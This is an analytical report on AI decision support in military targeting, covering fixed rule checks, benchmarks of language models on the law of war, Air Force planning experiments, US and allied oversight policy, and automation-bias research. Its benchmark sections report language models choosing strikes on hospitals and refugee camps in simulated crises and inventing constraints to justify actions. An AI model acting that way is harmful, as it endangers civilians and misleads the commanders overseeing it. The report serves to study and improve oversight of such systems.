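A fixed check depends on the facts that go into it. A program can compare the word "launcher" with a list of permitted targets without error, but a machine-learning model probably supplied the word, and such models make mistakes. The result of a target-type check is therefore an estimate, even though the rule is fixed. Area limits come closest to being mechanical, although somebody can still type a wrong coordinate.

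Hostile intent is the hardest part to automate. American forces define it as the threat of an imminent use of force, and under their standing rules "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. Software can report that a small boat is 900 metres from a warship, is closing at 30 knots and has not answered the radio. At that speed the boat would arrive in about a minute. Judging whether its crew means to attack or has a broken radio requires an inference about people, and a model trained on past encounters can offer at most a probability. The rules leave that judgment to the officer on the spot.

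### A strike proposal run through the checks

Suppose that, in the campaign against missile launchers near a port, software proposes striking a launcher in a warehouse yard and names a colonel as the approver. The second column lists the limits that the headquarters has set.

| Check | Limit | The proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Launchers and their fuel stores | Launcher, 94% model confidence | Passes |
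| Area and dates | Port district, this month | Inside both | Passes |
| Age of the newest image | 60 minutes for anything mobile | 95 minutes | Blocked |
| Independent sources | At least two | Three reports, two from the same drone flight | Passes, with the overlap flagged |
| Distance to a protected site | Under 200 metres, a lawyer must review | Clinic 140 metres away | Flagged for the lawyer |
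| Estimated civilian deaths | The top of the range decides who approves: 0, colonel; 1 to 5, division commander; more than 5, theatre commander | Most likely 2, range 0 to 7 | Sent up to the theatre commander |
| Rank of approver | Set by the estimate | Colonel | Blocked |

The old picture is enough to stop the strike. A launcher that drove off at 40 kilometres an hour just after the drone passed could now be more than 60 kilometres away. A hard block makes sense here because the picture is out of date however important the target is, and staff can get a new one by sending another drone.

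Other results depend on how someone wrote the rule. If the program counted reports instead of tracing their origins, it would count three sources for the proposal, and one mistake by the drone's analysts would count twice. The decision goes one level above the division commander because the threshold applies to the top of the range of estimated deaths. If it applied to the most likely figure, two deaths, the division commander could approve the strike. The law of war contains no such numbers, so a staff officer has to choose them, or a programmer will by default.

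A new drone pass shows the launcher still in the yard and a queue of people outside the clinic. The planner switches to a smaller bomb, which lowers the estimated death toll to one, with a range of zero to four. The image is now recent enough, the lawyer considers the clinic, and the proposal goes to the division commander. The software's checks still haven't established that the strike is lawful. The commander has to decide whether the identification is good enough and whether the possible deaths would be excessive. Waiting until the clinic closes might avoid those deaths, but none of the seven checks covers that option.

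### From the ethical governor to language models

The best-known early design is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed for autonomous weapons with US Army funding in the late 2000s. It sat between the part of the robot that proposed an action and the weapon. It allowed a shot only if no prohibition from the law of war applied and at least one instruction from the rules of engagement required it. The program then looked for the weapon and aim point that would do the least harm to civilians, and held fire if even that harm exceeded a limit tied to the target's military importance. In one simulation, it stopped a drone from firing on fighters gathered in a cemetery because its constraints protected cemeteries.

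The simulation supplied the most important facts, such as who was a fighter and where the cemetery began, which a real system would have had to infer from sensor data. The design also reduced proportionality to a limit on permitted harm, a step that Dorsey and other lawyers object to. It usefully separated the part that proposes actions from the part that checks them, so that a fault in one does not automatically disable the other.

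Decision-support software can keep that separation. Staff write each rule in machine-readable form, as a condition with a defined result. For example, a rule might block a strike if the target is mobile and the newest image is more than 60 minutes old. American artillery software has long checked fire missions against no-fire areas on a digital map in much this way. The Sanremo handbook's model rules also suit this format because they form a numbered menu with blanks for the staff to fill in. Engineers can test such rules thoroughly before a war, and the software can log which rule stopped a proposal. Engineers still have to decide what happens when rules conflict or information is missing. If nobody has entered the distance to the nearest protected site, the program should block the strike, but careless code might treat the blank as "none nearby" and allow it.

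Another approach is to give a language model the proposed strike and the rules as ordinary text, and ask which rules the strike might break. The model can handle wording that no programmer foresaw, such as a report of "families sheltering in the annex" that never uses the word "civilian". But its answer may change with the phrasing of the question, and it may cite a rule that doesn't exist. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that some models invented constraints when asked to justify an action. The paper recommends a separate checker that compares another model's output with doctrine, flags uncertainty and sends doubtful cases to a person.

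*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how to set up such a checker. It tested five language models on whether recommendations in 27 scenarios were lawful, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. The models agreed with the experts 89 per cent of the time on average when they followed a checklist written by military lawyers, and 71 per cent when they judged freely. They wrongly judged 6 per cent of the lawful recommendations to be unlawful with the checklist, and 20 per cent without it. With so few scenarios, a single case changes a model's score by almost four percentage points, but the checklist helped all five models.

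That result supports having lawyers break a rule into specific questions, a language model search the reports for answers, and fixed rules determine what happens next. However, the checklist also covered proportionality, where agreeing with the experts partly means agreeing with how they chose to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

An officer can question only what the screen shows, so a useful display for the launcher would give the civilian-harm estimate as "0 to 7, most likely 2", print the time of each image beside it, and show that two of the three reports came from the same drone. Before approving, the commander would have to type a reason, such as why the strike cannot wait until the clinic closes. Choosing "military necessity" from a drop-down menu would be quicker but nearly useless. The log would hold the version of the rules, the warnings and the typed reason, along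 with the records that investigators need.

Perry World House wants designers to make systems explainable and auditable from the start, and wants officers to keep the authority to question or override a recommendation. An officer who rejects a strike that passed every check may lose the force an opportunity, but if the same officer can approve a strike that failed one, the checks protect nobody. A cautious design would let anyone in the approval chain stop a strike, but let only a higher commander approve one that the software had blocked. Warnings that don't block a strike are weaker still, and users reportedly ignored prompts to re-verify old data before the strike on the school in Minab.

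### Vague terms, changing rules and old data

Rules of engagement use words such as "imminent" and "reasonable" because their drafters cannot foresee every situation. A program needs narrower definitions. A navy could define hostile intent as "within 500 metres, above 25 knots, no reply to two radio calls", but that would flag a fisherman with a fast boat and a broken radio, and would miss a slow boat full of explosives. The definition would be good enough to alert an officer, but it becomes dangerous if crews start to treat the alert as a finding of hostile intent.

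Software can also contain assumptions that nobody wrote down as a rule. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl gives the example of a system that identifies threats by how people walk. It may flag a civilian who has a disability or uses a walking aid, because its training data included few such people. An officer who shares the assumption will not notice the error by looking at the screen for longer. Greipl therefore thinks time requirements and similar safeguards may help but are unlikely to be enough.

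Perry World House writes that designers rarely build in safeguards for proportionality or collateral damage estimates, and that doing so is arguably impossible. That seems right about the final judgement of proportionality but too strong about the steps before it. A program can refer a strike with seven possible deaths to a higher commander, and can refuse to proceed if nobody has estimated the collateral damage.

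Rules change during operations, sometimes within hours. If a new order lowers the civilian-harm threshold at 10:00, a strike that a commander approved at 9:50 for 10:30 needs another check. Every copy of the software needs the new number, including one at a headquarters with a poor connection. If the rules are machine-readable, someone can make the change by editing a single value. A language model can be given the new order in its instructions but might still apply the old limit, so the force would have to test it again. The software's use can change as well. Perry World House notes that Maven's operators were the ones who began using it for targeting, so checks designed for the original purpose might not fit the new one.

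Even a correctly written rule can fail if its data are out of date. A no-strike list cannot protect a clinic that opened after the list was last updated. Designers could give every entry an expiry date and make the program report "unknown" instead of "no protected site nearby" if nobody has surveyed the district for 90 days. The US Defense Department says its centre for civilian protection has developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, along with an AI assistant. The department reports a 97 per cent cut in the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings during an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, object that nobody has independently verified this figure and that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate. They add that the centre shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

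The checks also don't guard against permissive rules. In the launcher case, the rules could be changed to accept images up to a day old, require the lawyer only within 100 metres, and let a colonel approve up to 30 expected deaths. The original proposal, with its 95-minute-old image and up to seven expected deaths, would then go straight to the colonel, and the log would record full compliance.

A limit of 30 is realistic. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites research that put the American casualty cut-off at 30 expected deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and, reportedly, at 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Accounts from Gaza describe other thresholds. Software would enforce any of these limits equally well. Writing a limit into a program makes it easy to find for anyone with access to the settings, but the public seldom has that access.

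### How language models score on the law of war

Drinkall tested which targets language models choose without such a filter. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 were each run through 30 simulated crises, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. Half the actions on the menu were military strikes, with five on military targets, five on places with both civilian and military uses, such as a railway station, and five on civilian places, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

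LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one civilian place in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 such attacks per run, respectively. Each run had room for 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian place only about once in 70 actions, but that rate would be unacceptable in a human planner. Across all three models, the expected deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use place rose as the crises went on, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

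Drinkall acknowledges that a menu on which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the casualty figures are rough averages from a few past incidents. No human players went through the same crises for comparison. The civilian places on the menu were clearly labelled, so a fixed rule could have removed them before the menu reached the model, but such a rule would not protect a hospital that the software had labelled as a warehouse.

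Ignorance of the law is probably not the main explanation, at least for GPT-4o. Johns and colleagues tested about 20 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps training text on rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. The topics included positive identification and weapons control status, which sets how freely air-defence crews may fire. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4 per cent each, and Mistral 7B, a small model, scored lowest, at 81.1 per cent. No model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions, though some refusals came on questions about when force was authorised.

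These questions mostly test recall. One describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and asks what limits it. The wrong answers are that any civilian death makes an attack illegal and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. The right answer restates the proportionality rule, and choosing it doesn't require judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Another question concerns the paperwork for generals' financial disclosures. In an earlier test, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models requests that openly violated humanitarian law. Most of the models refused, but few planners would phrase an unlawful request so openly.

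Li and colleagues tested newer models on tasks closer to real planning. They built 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, removed the names, and early in 2026 asked nine models to recommend a course of action in each. They then measured how often the recommendations stayed within the legal limits in the scenario.

| Models | Lawful recommendations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
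| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large open models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama-4-Maverick) | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop (Qwen3.5-4B, Phi-3 Mini, Llama-3.2-3B) | 31.0% to 38.5% |

If these scenarios were typical, a headquarters that put 100 such problems to the best model would receive about eight unlawful recommendations, with nothing to identify them. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. The larger commercial models mostly erred in close cases, while the small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The order at the top of the table should be treated with some caution because the three models that scored the answers were among the nine tested.

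Conflicting intelligence hurt performance more than missing intelligence did. On a separate scale for tactical quality, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when Li and colleagues removed 40 per cent of the information, but to 0.48 when they replaced the same share with contradictory reports. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the other. But in positive identification, a conflict between sources is a reason to hold off and look again.

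Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to run on weaker hardware cut its share of lawful recommendations from 31 to 7.5 per cent, so a force would learn little about the compressed model from a legal review of the full one. Letting models reason at length before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the five that could do so. Li and colleagues suggest that telling a model to list three legal constraints first might bring similar benefits with less computation, but their experiment tested the full reasoning mode and not this shortcut.

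All the leading models in these tests now have successors. No published benchmark of this kind appears to cover the models released later in 2026, or the versions that armed forces adapt and run on classified networks. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but a force would need to test that with its own rules of engagement before relying on it.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Shoker and Dorsey argue that a static benchmark reveals little about how a model will perform in a busy headquarters. They would test the model together with its data, screens, operators, chain of command and pace of work. The US Air Force comes closer to this in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. Software teams build planning tools in Las Vegas, and battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and other forces, try them in simulated operations.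 In the first experiment, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov, the battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, so some of any improvement could have come from practice.

The second experiment, in July 2025, tested the tools on pairing each target with a weapon or other means of dealing with it. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* calls these "match effectors" tasks. The tools answered in under ten seconds. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is far more than an officer could read.

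Many of the AI-generated plans may not have been useful. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* relays a speech in which Major General Robert Claude said that the machines worked about 400 times faster than people but that not all their plans were viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the general's measured tone with the enthusiasm of the Air Force's press release.

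In the third experiment, in September 2025, six companies and an in-house Air Force team built tools to draft whole courses of action, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problem. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations.

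The comparison sets the best machine against the people as a group. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given the people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, which the people tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had also reworked all the briefing data into a form its software could use. In a real crisis, somebody would have to do that work first, possibly in a hurry. Ohlund said that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use.

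A plan can be "viable and tactically valid" without being lawful. Henley's account says the tools considered factors including risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route, but it does not mention the law of war or rules of engagement. A plan could meet all those requirements and still call for bombing a clinic. The 97 per cent therefore cannot be compared with the 92 per cent that Claude Opus 4.6 scored for lawful recommendations.

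Later experiments have combined several tools. In May 2026, each simulation linked software from three teams to identify objects, match them with available forces and draft courses of action. If each step were right 97 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 91 per cent of the time. The Air Force was still analysing the data when Ohlund described the event in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). One captain said that the team could now complete five or six taskings in the time that one used to take, but this comparison does not measure errors.

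The next experiment was the first whose published accounts mention rules of engagement. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) dates it to July 2026 and reports that its scenarios included real-time changes to the rules, but gives no figures on how many of the machines' plans complied with them. The organisers could find out by having lawyers review every plan drafted after a change, once with a fixed filter in place and once without it.

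## What governments require of human oversight

Policy determines whether the Air Force has to run such a comparison, but the best-known American policy on human oversight covers weapons rather than tools that give advice. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise that policy, and committees in Congress drafted their own rules.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and last published a revision in January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the directive also requires the weapons to work as intended, stay within a set area, allow someone to stop them and resist enemy tampering.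 Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive does not define "appropriate". At UN talks in Geneva in 2018, American diplomats explained that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A person can also exercise judgement without manual control. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun for ten minutes against incoming missiles in open sea has judged when, where and why to use force, although nobody approves each burst. Doing the same beside a busy airport would call for much closer human involvement.

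The 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials sometimes talk as if it did. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive explains how the department may approve autonomous weapons.

Decision-support software mostly falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon system. The boundary is slightly unclear because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions functions that closely resemble decision support, such as identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking them. The directive therefore covers a missile battery that ranks incoming aircraft on its own screen, but apparently not a platform such as Maven, which ranks targets for any aircraft in the theatre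 and may do the same job for far more strikes.

The drafters did this because they wanted to prevent unintended engagements, in which a weapon hits something that nobody chose to hit. When software only advises, a person chooses the target, so that danger seems not to arise as long as the person has really examined the target. The directive does not require anyone to check this for advisory tools.

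CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. The CSIS proposal would close the gap, but it would run into an old problem with weapon reviews, which is that a great deal of ordinary office software feeds into targeting. It might work better to apply the weapon rules only when a program proposes attacking a particular person or place, which would exempt tools such as maps and fuel calculators.

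### The January strategy and the June memorandum

Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that called for an "AI-first" force and directed the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Decision support was one of the strategy's priorities, and one flagship project was to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

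The administration's case rests on speed. According to the strategy, moving too slowly was a greater risk than fielding AI that does not behave quite as its makers intend. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and named targeting cycles among the things AI improves. The argument has some merit for mobile targets. If a missile launcher needs twenty minutes to set up, fire and leave, a staff that takes an hour to approve a strike will be too late to protect anyone from it. The argument is weaker for a fixed target such as a warehouse, which can still be struck a week later.

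On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. According to Gallego, its aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He doubted that 90 days was enough time to study the risks, and asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by the recommendations of decision-support systems. He had not received a reply when NOTUS spoke to him about a week later.

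Horowitz was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons whatever the new text contained. That trust seems more justified for weapons than for decision-support software, because a crew soon notices when a missile misses. If software recommends the wrong house as a target, the bomb still hits where the crew aimed it, and the military may record the strike as a success.

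The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have finished one without publishing it, since a law passed in 2023 requires the Secretary to tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but not the public. The 2023 version is therefore the latest available to outsiders, who cannot know whether a revised version will cover decision support.

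### The human-judgement clause in the defence bill

Congress sets much of American defence policy through an annual National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The drafts for fiscal 2027 went further and proposed making human judgement a legal requirement.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defense bill on 10 June 2026. Most of the AI text came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it. It would write the Pentagon's policy of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, so that a Secretary could no longer rewrite it. The committee's version also borrowed an idea from a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human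 responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes that proposal as a way to keep people in authority over lethal force.

According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), "ultimate human responsibility" would mean that a commander or operator must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", ensure that the system complies with American and international law, and understand the context in which it operates. Liang adds that the systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and follow the rules of engagement as well as the law. The Pentagon would have to sort systems into two tiers by the level of human judgement each needs, train operators to question and override outputs, and keep a register of failures and near misses.

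The Senate text covers military AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, but its wording fits weapons better. An officer can terminate a drone's use of force, but Maven does not use force. An officer who can reject a recommendation with one click might satisfy the clause without having looked at the evidence. The duty to record the "logic" of target selection would also be hard to meet for a complex model.

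The House version explicitly covers advisory tools. A clause championed by Representative Sara Jacobs would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to include AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. The update would have to address testing, training, human intervention and audit trails, but the House left the content of those rules to the Pentagon. The other text before Congress set out fairly detailed duties, but they were suited to weapons.

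Some of the separate Senate bills were more specific. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for extra review, much as a well-designed filter would in the missile-launcher case. Adam Schiff's would require operators to assess whether outputs comply with the law, and would require testing in realistic surroundings with civilians present. Elissa Slotkin's would ban lethal weapons without appropriate human judgement, and would allow a waiver only if the system made no more errors than a trained human. Such a waiver would need to specify which kind of false-positive rate it uses.

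According to Just Security, none of the bills guarantees a reviewer a minimum amount of time or information, and they barely address what software does before the final approval.

The House passed its bill on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, though Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had each published a version that day. Myers's *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (2026) describes the latest draft as an attempt to rein in Hegseth on several fronts. The AI clauses described here come from the summer versions, which negotiators could alter or drop, and none binds the Pentagon until the bill becomes law. The Senate committee assigned the checking of these systems to the Pentagon's operational test office, but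 Liang reports that the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

### Civilian-protection staff and "stupid rules of engagement"

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, a year after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The plan created the civilian-protection centre that later lost most of its staff. It also placed specialists in military commands to help officers understand who lived near a target, estimate the risk to them and learn from past strikes. Just Security reports that funding and staffing for this work have fallen drastically since early 2025, although the policies formally remain in force.

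Hegseth has also attacked the rules under which American forces fight. Common Dreams, a progressive news site critical of him, links the cuts to his stated goal of "maximum lethality" and his contempt for "stupid rules of engagement". Hegseth argued in a 2024 book, and again to generals and admirals in September 2025, that overcautious rules get some troops killed by making them hesitate, let the enemy escape and prolong the war.

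Looser rules of engagement can be lawful, and Hegseth's complaint has some merit where a rule adds delay without protecting anyone. If a pilot must wait for a general's approval to hit a launcher in empty desert, the wait saves no civilians. Critics reply that the stricter rules exist largely because civilians are hard to see from the air, and that a force that kills civilians can lose local support.

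Unlike the looser rules, which allow commanders to do more, the staff cuts leave them with fewer specialists to inform their decisions, while their legal duty to verify targets stays the same. The Pentagon has responded partly by arguing that software can take over some of the work, citing the AI assistant that it says checks information about civilian surroundings far faster than before. Commanders would then depend more on software to catch other software's mistakes, with fewer people to notice if both programs used the same old map.

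### Allied policy and the Political Declaration

Britain's policy is broader than the American directive. Its 2022 statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* sets principles for all defence AI, so the policy covers a targeting aid even if it isn't classed as a weapon. Among other things, people must properly understand a system's outputs, and someone must be clearly responsible for the system. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, turns the principles into procedures and puts senior officers in charge of applying them. For weapons that select and attack targets, Britain insists on "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as open to interpretation as the American wording.

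NATO's 2021 principles for AI also cover more than weapons. Under them, people should be able to understand and trace an AI system, and switch it off if it does something unintended. The alliance bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so the principles now apply to a working targeting platform, but they do not specify how many sources an officer should check.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Among official texts, it comes closest to addressing over-reliance. It covers decision support as well as weapons, and one clause asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand what it can and cannot do and can reduce the risk of automation bias. It is one of the few official texts that treat the user's state of mind as something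 a government has to manage.

The declaration is not legally binding, and no one inspects the training. The clause also addresses only the risk of trusting a machine too much. A course that only warned officers against trusting software could lead them to ignore it when it is right, for instance when it reports that a bus has stopped beside the target. Training for calibrated trust would have to show them where a particular system does well and where it fails.

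### The UN talks

For more than a decade, diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. Their draft text in 2025 and 2026 described such weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. A treaty based on that description would not cover advisory software, because a person intervenes between the recommendation and the strike.

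The General Assembly began a broader process in December 2024 with a resolution on AI in the military domain. The Secretary-General collected governments' views in 2025, and states agreed to hold informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. This process covers decision support, but informal exchanges create no obligations. Governments have struggled to agree even on non-binding texts. At a separate summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles. The United States and China did not.

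The ICRC wants binding rules for autonomous weapons, including a ban on those that target people. Its position on decision-support tools is milder. It accepts that they can help commanders comply with the law, but insists that people must make the legal judgements and says that forces may have to slow down to let them do so.

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, goes further and wants states to halt AI-based target recommendations until rules exist. Its case is strongest for systems such as Lavender that nominate people as targets. But the proposal must define "recommendation". If a yellow box around a launcher counts as one, a general halt would stop tools whose output an analyst can easily check. It might also remove software that helps planners reduce civilian harm.

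The United States and Russia, among others, have long held that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. They can fairly point out that distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every strike, whatever software proposed it, and that a new treaty would restrain only the states that obey it. But these duties are general. The law requires feasible checks but does not state how long a check should take or what error rate is too high, and states that reject new rules have seldom published their own answers. A government could publish minimum standards for its own forces without a treaty.

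### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the same disagreement about who sets the limits arose over a contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Anthropic had supplied the models on the condition that they not be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use them for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon stopped working with the company and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. It also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other defence contractors.

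The Pentagon argued that the law and the chain of command should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that no commander should need a supplier's permission during an operation. Anthropic argued that its models were not yet reliable enough to control weapons on their own and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Liang calls the Pentagon's measures coercive and unprecedented. *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* reports that the Federation of American Scientists finds the phrase "all lawful purposes" nebulous. Even if the Pentagon is right about who should be in charge, the word "lawful" may give little guidance, because lawyers disagree about what the law requires of people who use these systems.

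Neither restriction covered advice, so a model could help pick targets under both Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's as long as a person approved each strike. Critics object that approval alone is a weak safeguard. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses raised this objection before Congress in September, arguing that faster software recommendations leave less time to intervene. In the worked example of 925 flagged people, the reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each name would have met both sets of terms.

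### Which requirements anyone can check

A requirement is useful to an inspector, a court or a parliamentary committee if evidence could show that a force had broken it. Several of the rules can be checked this way, at least in principle.

| Requirement | Where it appears | Evidence that could show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the system's limits | Political Declaration; Senate draft | Course records, and results of exercises with planted errors |
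| Testing before use | Directive 3000.09, for weapons; House and Senate drafts | Error rates for each task, place and type of target |
| Records of targeting decisions | Senate draft | Missing data, software versions or reviewers' actions |
| Power to stop or override | Directive 3000.09, for weapons; Senate draft | A drill in which an operator tries to do it |
| Enough time for review | None of these texts sets a minimum | Minutes spent on each target, from the log |
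| "Appropriate" human judgement | Directive 3000.09; Senate draft | None until someone defines the term |
| "Context-appropriate human involvement" | British policy | None until someone defines the term |

Even rules that can be checked can produce weak evidence. An attendance list proves that officers attended a course, but only an exercise that includes wrong recommendations among correct ones can show whether they learned to catch the errors. Tests that leave out the user have a similar weakness. Shoker and Dorsey point out that developers tune many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage people to defer to the models, and testing a model alone would not reveal this effect.

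Records of AI use matter most after something has gone wrong. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, when critics pressed the United States about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US defense department replied that it could not determine whether it had used AI. If the department cannot determine that, it also cannot find out whether a reviewer trusted the software too much.

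Review time would be the easiest of these to measure, but it is the one the texts leave out. Suppose a headquarters approves 1,000 targets in a day and ten officers share the work, each on a 12-hour shift. Without breaks, one officer could spend about seven minutes on each target. At 30 minutes a target, the pace of the careful reviewer in the worked example, the same list would need 42 officers. A minimum time would not guarantee a careful check, since an officer can leave a file open without reading it, so the log would also have to record which images and reports the officer opened.

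## Laboratory evidence on over-reliance from aviation and medicine

Even if a log shows that an officer opened every image and spent ten minutes on a target, the officer may have missed a mistake by the software. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how often people miss such mistakes in experiments where students, pilots and doctors use an automated aid with errors planted in its advice. The idea of automation bias comes from these experiments.

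### The cockpit experiments

The American psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran the best-known early experiments, with support from NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the agency, describes one in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this group that the aid could be wrong, whereas the gauges and map were always right.

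Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

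The aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided students. They gained about eleven correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have stopped improving their overall score once it failed on roughly one event in five, assuming they still relied on it as much. But this comparison counts every error equally. In targeting, a single wrong instruction could kill a family, so a better average score would not settle whether a force should use the aid.

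Another experiment, with 144 students, tested whether having a partner reduces errors. Some students worked alone and others with a co-pilot, who shared the monitoring but also had to solve multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the students who worked alone.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a similar study with professional pilots in a flight simulator. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to falsely remember confirming signs that had never appeared. An officer could likewise sincerely misremember checking a target and mislead an investigator, which is another reason to log what the officer opened.

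Two reviews summed up this early work. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that over-reliance affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on health care. They found that decision aids usually improved performance, but researchers often overlooked the new errors the aids introduced. Most of the aids in these studies were alarms, autopilots and rule-based reminders, which are much simpler than current AI.

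### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

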